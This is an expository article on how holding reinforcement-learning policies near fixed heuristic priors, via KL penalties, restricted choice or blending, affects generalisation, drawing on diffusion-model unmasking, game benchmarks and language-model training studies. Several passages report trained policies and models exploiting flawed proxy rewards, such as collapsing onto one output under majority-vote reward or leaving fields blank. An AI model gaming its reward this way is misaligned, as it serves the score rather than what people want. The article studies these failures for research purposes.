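# Why holding reinforcement learning close to a fixed heuristic can improve generalisation, even when it lowers training reward

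## Policies, training reward and fixed heuristic priors

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Many of the tasks people use it for already have a simple handwritten rule that works fairly well. One such task is text generation with masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. At each step the model computes how probable each word is at each blank (strictly each token, which may be a piece of a word), and a separate rule decides which blank to fill. The usual rule picks the blank with the highest token confidence, which *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, 2026) defines as the probability of the most likely word at a blank. A variant ranks blanks by margin, the difference in probability between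 the two most likely words.

The order in which the model fills blanks matters because each word it places becomes context for the others. Hong, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, illustrate this with a puzzle about two men, Robert and Tom, who live in two houses. One man's favourite food is pizza and the other's is hamburgers. The clues are that Robert lives in the first house and that Tom likes pizza, and the model must fill in a name and a food for each house. The name for the first house is trivial because a clue states it. Starting with the second house is harder because the model must make several inferences at once. Hong and colleagues kept the text model (LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with eight billion parameters) unchanged and trained a much smaller network to choose which blank to fill. That network may depart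 from the confidence rule, but training keeps it close to the rule.

The claim is that a learned policy held close to a simple rule of this kind can do better on new cases than a policy trained for reward alone, even when the constraint lowers its reward on the training cases.

### Reward, policy gradients and the generalisation gap

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In the puzzle, the situation $s$ is the half-filled sheet and the clues, and each action $a$ is a choice of one open blank. The small network is a policy, which researchers call an unmasking policy. The confidence rule is also a policy, and it puts all its probability on a single blank. The text model belongs to the environment rather than to either policy. The environment is the fixed process that turns a choice of blank into the next half-filled sheet.

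The reward is a number that scores the outcome. On maths questions, an external checker typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Often the reward is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In training from human feedback, the reward is the output of a model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers this kind of training at length.

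Policy gradient methods are the standard way to raise the average reward $J$ of a neural-network policy with parameters $\theta$. The program samples some actions, looks at the rewards, and moves the parameters along

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it.

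Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network that older methods train to predict reward. The program makes a group of attempts at the same question and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}.$$

Suppose three attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Every choice within an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so a bad choice in a correct attempt also becomes more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, comparing them teaches the policy nothing, so *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) discards such groups and draws new questions.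 *TIPS* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

GRPO also restrains each policy update through clipping, but this doesn't keep the policy close to a fixed heuristic. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so one batch of samples gives no further incentive to move that probability beyond a set range, 20 per cent either way in Shibaev and colleagues' work. The old probability comes from the policy that produced the latest batch, so the reference point moves during training, and enough small updates can carry the policy any distance from where it began.

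Training reward is the policy's average reward on the $n$ cases used for learning. Held-out reward, or test reward, is its average on new cases that played no part in learning. Write $r_\pi(q)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ on question $q$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that questions come from:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_\pi(q_i), \qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[r_\pi(q)].$$

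The generalisation gap is $J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$. Researchers cannot compute the average $J_{\text{test}}$ exactly, so they estimate it on a separate set of questions. For example, Zhang and colleagues train on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two collections of maths questions, and measure accuracy on 1,819 other questions.

In a hypothetical example of the claimed pattern, a freely trained policy might score 0.90 on its training cases and 0.70 on new ones, while a constrained policy might score 0.80 and 0.75. The constrained policy is better because it scores higher on new cases. It also has a smaller gap between its two scores, 0.05 rather than 0.20, but a small gap alone is weak evidence of a good policy. The untouched heuristic never learned from the training cases, so its gap is close to zero however bad it is.

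Two other benefits of the constraint can be mistaken for better generalisation. If the constrained run earns more reward on the training cases as well as on new ones, the constraint has made optimisation more reliable. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a constrained policy may serve people better because it exploits the flaw less, and this can happen even on the training cases.

In statistical terms, holding a policy close to a fixed heuristic prior adds bias but should reduce variance. Bias is the systematic error that remains because the prior is not the best policy. Variance is how much the learned policy would change with a different training sample or random seed.

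### What counts as a fixed heuristic prior

A fixed heuristic prior is a hand-built rule for choosing actions. Its designers set it before training, and training keeps the learned policy close to it throughout without changing the rule itself. The confidence rule fits this definition because people wrote it, although the confidences it ranks come from a learned text model. Sometimes the rule also has a setting that somebody tuned on data. Shibaev and colleagues use a randomised version that picks blanks with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{confidence}/\tau)$, and they chose the temperature $\tau$ for maths by trying seven values on 256 training questions. Strictly speaking, this fits the prior to data, but it fits only one number, while their learned policy has about 300,000 parameters.

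Several other ways of putting prior knowledge into reinforcement learning have similar names. Wu (2026) covers some of them in *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning*, a lecture for transport engineers.

A heuristic reward puts the designer's hunch into the score rather than the choice of action. Hong and colleagues use one alongside their prior. On maths questions, they add to the reward the sum of the log-probabilities that the text model assigns to its own words. A heuristic reward gives training one more thing to maximise without holding the policy near any known behaviour, so the policy can end up doing something the designer didn't want. Wu gives examples from driving. A policy rewarded for average traffic speed can learn to block the on-ramp, and a car rewarded for centring itself in its lane can collect the reward repeatedly by drifting out and coming back.

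Potential-based reward shaping is a special kind of added reward with a guarantee attached. The designer supplies a function $h(s)$, a guess at how promising each situation is, and the program receives an extra $\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$ at every step, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps the extras cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0).$$

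If $h$ is zero for finished sheets, the shaping bonuses add up to $-h(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting sheet, so it is the same for every order of filling the blanks. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) note in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The policy that earned most on the training cases before shaping still earns most after it, even if some of its reward came from lucky accidents. Shaping may change how fast training finds that policy, though Cheng and colleagues warn that it need not speed training up. It cannot move the optimum away from a policy that overfits.

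Cheng and colleagues' method is closer to a fixed heuristic prior. It blends the guess $h$ into the reward and shortens the program's planning horizon, which changes the best policy. They describe this as accepting bias to reduce variance. But their "heuristic" is an estimate of future reward, not a rule for choosing actions, and its influence fades as data accumulate, while a fixed prior's influence remains.

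A fixed prior differs from a starting point in the same way. A common recipe is to train the policy to imitate some source of good behaviour and then switch to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues first train their policy on reference answers to learn which words should be visible, then train it on the correctness of final answers, with no term in the objective that pulls it back. After the warm-up, reward alone determines where the search goes. In practice the distinction is less sharp. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that people rarely train these models to convergence, so a policy typically ends up fairly near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. A short run from a good start is therefore a weak constraint, though nobody deliberately set its strength.

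The last related case is a frozen learned model. In training from human feedback, the reference policy (any fixed policy from which training penalises departures) is usually a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is mathematically the same as for a hand-built rule, but a learned model also has errors that come from its own training sample. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *EXPERTGEN* with a simulated robot. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task from scripted policies, trained a neural network to imitate them, and froze it. The network's success rates were quite unlike the scripts'. At lifting a peach, the script succeeded in 60.9 per cent of trials and the network in 28.5 per cent, while at opening a drawer the script succeeded in 28.1 per cent and the network in 77.6 per cent. Evidence about frozen models therefore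 applies only indirectly to hand-built rules.

### Imposing the prior by a penalty

The most common way to hold a policy to a prior is to charge it for moving away. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior. It is zero when the two policies are equal, and it grows as $\pi$ puts probability on actions to which $\pi_0$ gives little. Training then maximises reward minus the charge:

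$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

A larger constraint strength $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer the prior but leaves less room to increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Take $\beta$ outside and put everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\pi(a)}.$$

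The numerator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the numerator by $Z\pi^*(a)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this argument for whole sequences of actions, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule, in which $e^{r/\beta}$ acts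 as evidence that updates the prior belief $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$, which is why $\pi_0$ is called a "prior".

To see what the formula does, go back to the two houses and suppose the model has already filled in Robert. Three blanks remain. The sensible next step is the name in the second house, which can only be Tom, and after that both foods follow. Suppose that filling in a food first amounts to tossing a coin between pizza and hamburger, so that the sheet comes out right half the time. Suppose also that the text model is overconfident about food, so that a randomised confidence rule gives the three blanks prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the unnormalised weights are $0.7e^{0.5} = 1.154$, $0.2e^{0.5} = 0.330$ and $0.1e^{1} = 0.272$, with a sum of 1.756. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponents are ten times larger and the weights become 103.9, 29.7 and 2,202.6. Dividing by the sums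 gives these policies:

| Next blank | Reward | Prior | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first house | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Food, second house | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Name, second house | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.155 | 0.943 | 1 |
| Average reward | | 0.550 | 0.577 | 0.971 | 1 |

The policy stays close to the heuristic at $\beta = 1$ but has moved far from it at $\beta = 0.1$. The most likely action changes when the reward advantage divided by $\beta$ equals the log of the prior's seven-to-one preference, so $0.5/\beta = \log 7$ and $\beta \approx 0.26$. Enough reward can therefore always overcome the penalty, provided the prior gives the action some probability. The two food blanks earn the same reward, and their ratio stays at 3.5 to 1 in both penalised columns. Nicolicioiu and colleagues make the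 general point that equal rewards cancel out of such a comparison, so the prior determines the ratio.

The bottom row shows how the penalty lowers reward. Korbak and colleagues write that "almost always some reward needs to be sacrificed." Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward. If the rewards in the table held equally well for new puzzles, the penalty would only make the policy worse, so the case for it depends on training rewards being an unreliable guide to new cases.

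The KL penalty rules out any action with zero prior probability, because zero times $e^{r/\beta}$ is zero for any reward and any positive $\beta$. This is a problem for the plain confidence rule, which gives every blank but one a probability of zero. Taken literally, the penalty would be infinite for any policy except the rule itself. Hong and colleagues deal with this in several ways, including softening the rule with a temperature, so that every blank has some chance, and replacing the KL divergence with a cross-entropy penalty, $-\log \pi(a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the heuristic's choice. The cross-entropy penalty depends only on the probability of $a_0$, not on how the policy distributes the rest. In the puzzle, with the rule choosing the first house's food and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under cross-entropy follows the rule 20 per cent of the time and picks the name in the second house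 80 per cent of the time, whereas under the KL penalty it would never pick the name.

In Hong and colleagues' theory, the penalty compares the finished texts that the two policies produce. Nobody can compute this for long texts, because it means summing over every order that leads to the same text, so in training the penalty compares the sequences of choices instead. This comparison is stricter. For example, two policies that fill the blanks in different orders but always produce the same text have zero divergence when their texts are compared, but a positive divergence when their choices are.

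### Restricting the choice, and blending

A hard restriction removes some actions altogether. In the form that Hong and colleagues use for maths questions, the policy may choose only among the $K$ blanks with the highest confidence:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(a,s)}}{\sum_{b \in \text{top-}K(s)} e^{f(b,s)}} \quad \text{for } a \in \text{top-}K(s), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $f$ is the score that the network computes for each blank. With $K = 1$ this is the confidence rule again, and with $K$ equal to the number of blanks there is no restriction. Hong and colleagues set $K = 5$ and fill an answer of 128 tokens in blocks of 32, so at the start of a block the policy chooses among 5 candidates out of 32.

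The policy cannot choose outside the permitted set, however much reward that would earn. In the puzzle with $K = 2$, it can choose either food but not the name, so its average reward stays at 0.5 however long it trains, below the randomised heuristic's 0.55. Within the permitted set, the constraint does not favour the heuristic's top choice. Hong and colleagues also add a KL penalty towards an even choice among the five permitted blanks, so their maths set-up combines a restricted set with a penalty. The permitted set also changes from step to step. A blank that is excluded now may be permitted once a neighbouring word is filled in, though in the puzzle this happens too late, because the policy has already had to guess at random.

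A restriction can apply to only part of a decision. Zhang and colleagues let their policy decide which positions of the text are visible, while a fixed schedule sets how many should be visible on average at each step. They added the schedule because a policy free to set its own pace left most positions blank until the last step and then filled them all at once. Training cannot change the schedule, although it can erase the warm-up that the policy starts from.

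Blending mixes the heuristic's choice with the learned one:

$$\pi_{\text{blend}} = \lambda\, \pi_0 + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{learned}}.$$

The constraint strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the heuristic has no influence, to 1, where it alone determines the policy. Where actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or an order quantity, the same formula can average the actions themselves, and there is a theorem for blends on how much variance the prior removes. When the formula averages probabilities, every action can still be chosen, but none can be chosen every time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the puzzle's best blend picks the name with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$ and earns 0.775 on average. Increasing the reward for the name would not raise this probability, whereas a KL penalty with a small $\beta$ would have let the policy pick the name almost every time.

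The other variant, which engineers call residual policy learning, adds a learned correction to the heuristic's output. In Wu's example, a car's acceleration is the output of a standard car-following formula plus a correction from a neural network. The heuristic constrains the policy more tightly when the correction is kept small. If the formula gives 1.0 metre per second squared and the network can add or subtract at most 0.5, the acceleration can only be between 0.5 and 1.5. Without a limit, the network can cancel the formula's output and produce any acceleration.

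Shibaev and colleagues' unmasking policy belongs at the unlimited end. It computes a score for each position by adding a learned correction $\Delta$ to the confidence $c$, and when it picks a position the probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{(c + \Delta)/\tau} = e^{c/\tau} \times e^{\Delta/\tau}.$$

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, a prior multiplied by an exponential, with $\Delta/\tau$ in place of $r/\beta$. But in the penalised problem $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large departures, whereas Shibaev and colleagues use no KL penalty and no cap. The correction starts at exactly zero, so training begins from the randomised confidence rule. The confidence is also an input to the correction, with a direct linear weight, and a weight of −1 would remove it from the score entirely. The heuristic still seems to help, since a version without the added confidence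 term, started from random weights, did somewhat worse on both maths benchmarks. But that comparison changed both the starting point and the formula. By the definitions above, this heuristic is closer to a starting point than to a fixed prior.

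## How reinforcement learning overfits its training set

A policy overfits when training keeps raising its reward on the training cases while its reward on new cases of the same kind levels off or falls. A constraint that lowers training reward can raise test reward only if some of the reward it gives up does not carry over to new cases, and overfitting produces reward of that kind. If test reward falls, a constraint might prevent the damage. It would sacrifice little if test reward only levels off, because the extra training reward is then useless but harmless.

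### Overfitting and two failures that resemble it

A policy overfits when it memorises coincidences in its finite set of training cases. For example, an unmasking policy trained on a few hundred logic puzzles might learn to start with the third blank when the puzzle is about a man called Robert. If that order worked only by coincidence in those puzzles, the habit raises training reward but doesn't help on new puzzles.

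*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) directly tests for memorising. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the researchers divided the possible states into three bins and multiplied the reward in some or all of the bins by random numbers between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each starting state but differed between starting states, so learning them for one starting state did not help with another. A policy trained from a single starting state learned the random rewards. With 100 starting states, the network could not memorise all the random rewards and learned the true reward instead, except when every bin was randomised and there was no true reward left to learn.

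A policy can fail on new kinds of test case even if it has not memorised its training set. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to take the code of a short function and an output, and find two inputs that produce that output. The model scored about 90 per cent on six functions that were absent from training, so it had not just memorised the 18 training functions. But it scored 6 per cent on functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs, which never occurred in training. The model worked backwards through the code in 85 per cent of its responses to the familiar kind of problem, but in fewer than half on the three hardest test sets, where it often listed candidate strings until it ran out of space.

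A flawed proxy reward causes problems even on the training cases. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the answer checker with a majority vote, which rewards an attempt for matching the model's most common answer. One model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps because it had converged on a single output that maximised agreement. Testing it on new questions with the same reward would not expose the problem, since the model can agree with itself just as well on those questions. A common remedy is to penalise the model being trained for diverging from a frozen model.

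These failures leave different traces when researchers measure more than one score:

| Failure | Reward on training cases | Reward on new cases of the same kind | Reward on cases of a different kind | Real quality on training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising the training set | High | Low | Usually low | Good |
| Test cases of a different kind | High | High | Low | Good |
| Exploiting a flawed proxy | High | High | Varies | Poor |

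Only memorising is overfitting in the strict sense. The generalisation gap is the difference in the same reward between training cases and new cases of the same kind, so the other two failures can occur while the gap is close to zero. In practice, test results often mix the three failures, because many test sets contain cases that are new and also differ from the training cases in difficulty or subject.

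### Early evidence from games

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing policies on the levels they had trained on, which hid overfitting. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) used separate training and test levels in a simple version of the game *Zelda*. A policy trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the four other human-designed levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of them it did worse than random play. Training on four levels gave scores of about 7 to 8 on those four, but only 1.91 on the fifth.

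Generating a fresh level for every attempt helped. After 100 million steps, a policy trained this way scored 4.38 out of 6.87 on new levels from the same generator. But generated levels could differ from the ones people design. In *Frogs*, a game about crossing roads and rivers, one policy won 57 per cent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty and none of the human-designed ones. It failed on the human-designed levels because they were a different kind of level, not because it had memorised its training levels.

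Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated memorising with a game called CoinRun, in which a character must get past obstacles to a coin at the far end of the level. A program builds each level from a number, so training and test levels come from exactly the same distribution. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies for 256 million steps on sets of different sizes and repeated everything five times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network and by a larger one:

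| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, increasing the training levels from 100 to 16,000 lowered the training score by 10 points and raised the test score by 21. A lower training reward can therefore accompany a higher test reward, although the cause here was more data rather than a constraint.

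Cobbe and colleagues also tried several constraints with the training set fixed at 500 levels. Penalising large weights narrowed the gap, and so did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding randomness to the choice of action improved generalisation more than either. One way they did this was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. With $|A|$ actions to choose from, the entropy of a policy is

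$$H(\pi) = \log |A| - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

so the bonus is a KL penalty towards the policy that picks every action equally often. That policy is a fixed prior with no knowledge of the game at all, and holding the learned policy closer to it still improved performance on new levels.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to the 16 Procgen games. Policies overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In a further experiment, policies trained on one fixed sequence of levels, much as in an ordinary video game. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

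In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the training score as well as the test score, so better generalisation does not always come with lower training reward. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to skills that carry over from one training level to another.

These comparisons show low test scores, but Zhang, Ballas and Pineau saw something the comparisons don't show, which is test scores falling as training continued. In one task, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. When the policy trained from a single starting state, it first learned something simple that helped slightly from new starting states, then lost that benefit as it fitted the one it trained on. This is the severe form of overfitting, though it occurred with only one training example.

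### Long training of language models

Language models have already had a great deal of training before reinforcement learning begins, so results from games may not carry over to them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues looked for overfitting in a common set-up in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection for 20 epochs, or passes through the problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. They left out the KL penalty because earlier work had found that it can do harm when the reward is exact.

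For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems rose together. Training success then climbed from 68.69 to 77.06 per cent, while held-out accuracy stayed at about 72 per cent. The generalisation gap (training success minus held-out accuracy) therefore went from about −3 points to +5. This eight-point change is more informative than either level, because the negative gap suggests that the two sets of problems were not equally hard or that the two measurements differed in some other way.

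Much of the later training was on problems the model could already solve. Over the whole run, the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent.

The model did lose something on new problems, but average accuracy hides it. Chen and colleagues also measured Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. For a problem with success probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

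$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent on a hard problem, average accuracy barely changes, but the problem's Pass@256 drops from 92 to 23 per cent. On two harder collections, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average accuracy rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between epochs 5 and 20, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this fall to training, which reinforces the correct solutions that the model already samples often and so takes probability away from the rarer ones.

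This is weaker evidence for a constraint than it may seem, because the reward was for accuracy per attempt, which late training did not lower and may have raised slightly. In a variant of the method that gives correct attempts less weight, held-out MATH accuracy was 74.0 per cent after 5 epochs, 75.6 after 10 and 76.5 after 20, and OlympiadBench accuracy rose from 36.3 to 38.5. Chen and colleagues trained each method once, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Stopping early, which is a weak constraint, would have kept more of the rare solutions but given slightly lower accuracy.

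Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, come closer to testing a constraint. Every ten steps, they computed how each weight matrix had changed from the original model and kept only the strongest component of that change, its rank-1 component. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, this replaces a million separate changes with a pattern that 2,000 numbers can describe. They rescaled the component to the size of the full change, added it to the original weights, and trained for another ten steps.

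Ye and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a different model for each. Ordinary GRPO earned clearly more training reward on both, but the test scores differed only slightly. They call this implicit reward overfitting.

Calling this overfitting is right only if the same training questions came up repeatedly. A policy's reward on its first attempt at a question is a held-out score, which memorising cannot have raised. The resets may also have lowered the restricted policy's training reward by disturbing the weights every ten steps. The restricted policy only roughly matched the ordinary one on new questions, and it did clearly worse on a safety test. In a separate check, Ye and colleagues applied the restriction once to several models after training. One model's safety score fell from 77.4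 to 73.2, and its instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6. They conclude that the restriction is not useful for improving training.

### Training on very few examples

If language models memorise, it should be obvious when the training set is small. Rahman and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Llama families with GRPO on between 8 and 2,048 examples. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. For each run, they recorded the saturation step, the first step at which training reward reached 99 per cent of its maximum.

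Trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate. By then it had gained 29.7 points on held-out MATH problems and 10.5 on a science test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on the MATH problems and 3.9 on the science test. Further training added little for either model.

A model cannot learn much mathematics from eight problems, so most of Qwen's gain must come from abilities it already had. Some of the gain may not be mathematical. Chen and colleagues point out that a checker that looks for a boxed answer also rewards the model for boxing its answer, and they attribute part of the gains from short training to this. At the step where the eight-problem runs saturated, runs with 2,048 problems scored no better on average on the held-out maths tests. So a tiny training set does not by itself lower test scores relative to a larger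 one, at least early in training. Training set size mattered more for Llama, which needed at least 512 examples to generalise well.

Rahman and colleagues interpret Llama's fast saturation as memorisation. To check, they had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. Far fewer of Llama's correct maths answers passed than of Qwen's, so Llama often reached the right answer with reasoning that did not support it.

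They also replaced a share of the correct answers in the training set with wrong ones, a rough counterpart to the random rewards in the cart-and-pole experiment. Llama's training reward on maths followed almost the same curve however many answers were wrong, up to 90 per cent, but its test accuracy fell once half or more were wrong. Llama had fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones, which suggests memorising but doesn't quite prove it. Each wrong answer was the one the model gave most often, and learning to repeat a frequent mistake takes less memorising than learning an arbitrary answer.

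Earlier training seems to explain the difference between the families. Rahman and colleagues took the Llama base model, trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. When they repeated reinforcement learning on eight examples, training reward rose for longer and the gains on new problems were much larger. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

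### Training as a choice between policies

The same training problems can thus lead to a general skill in one model and to memorised answers in another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple account of how this could happen. They treat the starting model as a mixture of several policies and suppose that training changes only how often each one is in use. Let policy $i$ have weight $w_i$ in the mixture and average training reward $r_i$, so that the mixture earns $J = \sum_i w_i r_i$. If the weights come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, following the gradient of $J$ gives

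$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Policies that earn less than the maximum reward $r^*$ eventually die out. Where two policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the maximum, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - J),$$

which is positive whenever $i$ starts with more weight and the mixture has not yet reached the maximum. Suppose one policy with weight 0.3 follows a general rule, another with weight 0.2 recites memorised answers, and both earn full training reward. The general rule then gains on the memorised answers throughout training. If the starting weights were the other way round, the memorised answers would gain instead. The training reward is the same in both cases and has no influence on which of the two wins.

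This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that the outcome depends on the model's earlier training, though they did not test the mixture account. Under that account, a KL penalty would keep the probabilities of equally rewarded actions in the same ratio as in the prior, which would stop the drift towards whichever option began ahead. It would favour the option that generalises better only if the prior already did.

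Barzdukas and colleagues created an extreme example of this effect by fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on multiple-choice questions labelled either A or B, with responses from two invented characters. Alice answers the questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards, the model played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions. The two sets of questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer B questions.

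B questions never appeared in this training, so the collapse is a failure on a different kind of case rather than strict overfitting. Barzdukas and colleagues also acknowledge that it is artificial by design. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning can reduce performance on unseen cases to nothing while everything measured in training improves.

### What decides the size of the gap

Training and test scores sometimes stay close. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to produce output in a strict format for three tasks: rendering English as sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names from sentences. A grammar blocked every invalid word, and a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward by scoring how likely the output was given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. For the smallest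 model, with one billion parameters, the training and test scores stayed close throughout.

Several features of the set-up could explain the small gap. The training sets held 2,000 to 4,000 inputs, and training used each one only twice. The learning rate was low, and training updated only small added matrices, leaving the original weights frozen. A weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) also discouraged the model from moving away from the original. Tuccio and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their results don't show whether the penalty kept the gap small.

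The small gap between training and test scores also didn't guarantee good results. When the reward was only the likelihood of the output, the model left blank 23.7 per cent of the name fields that should have had an entry, up from 8.6 per cent before training. Blank fields are valid and easy to predict, so the model was exploiting a flaw in the reward that was barely visible in the gap.

Across these studies, the number and variety of training cases most clearly affect the gap between training and test performance, and how many cases are enough depends on the task. About ten starting states were enough for a simple swinging arm in Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's experiments, whereas CoinRun took thousands of levels. In a game that involved recognising handwritten digits, a gap remained even with 10,000 training images. More play does not make up for a lack of variety, as shown by the Procgen policies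 that practised the same sequence of levels over and over.

Training for more epochs gives the policy more chances to fit the details of each training case. In Chen and colleagues' run, training and held-out scores rose together for five epochs before they diverged, while Tuccio and colleagues stopped after two. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a short run may end before there is any overfitting for a constraint to prevent.

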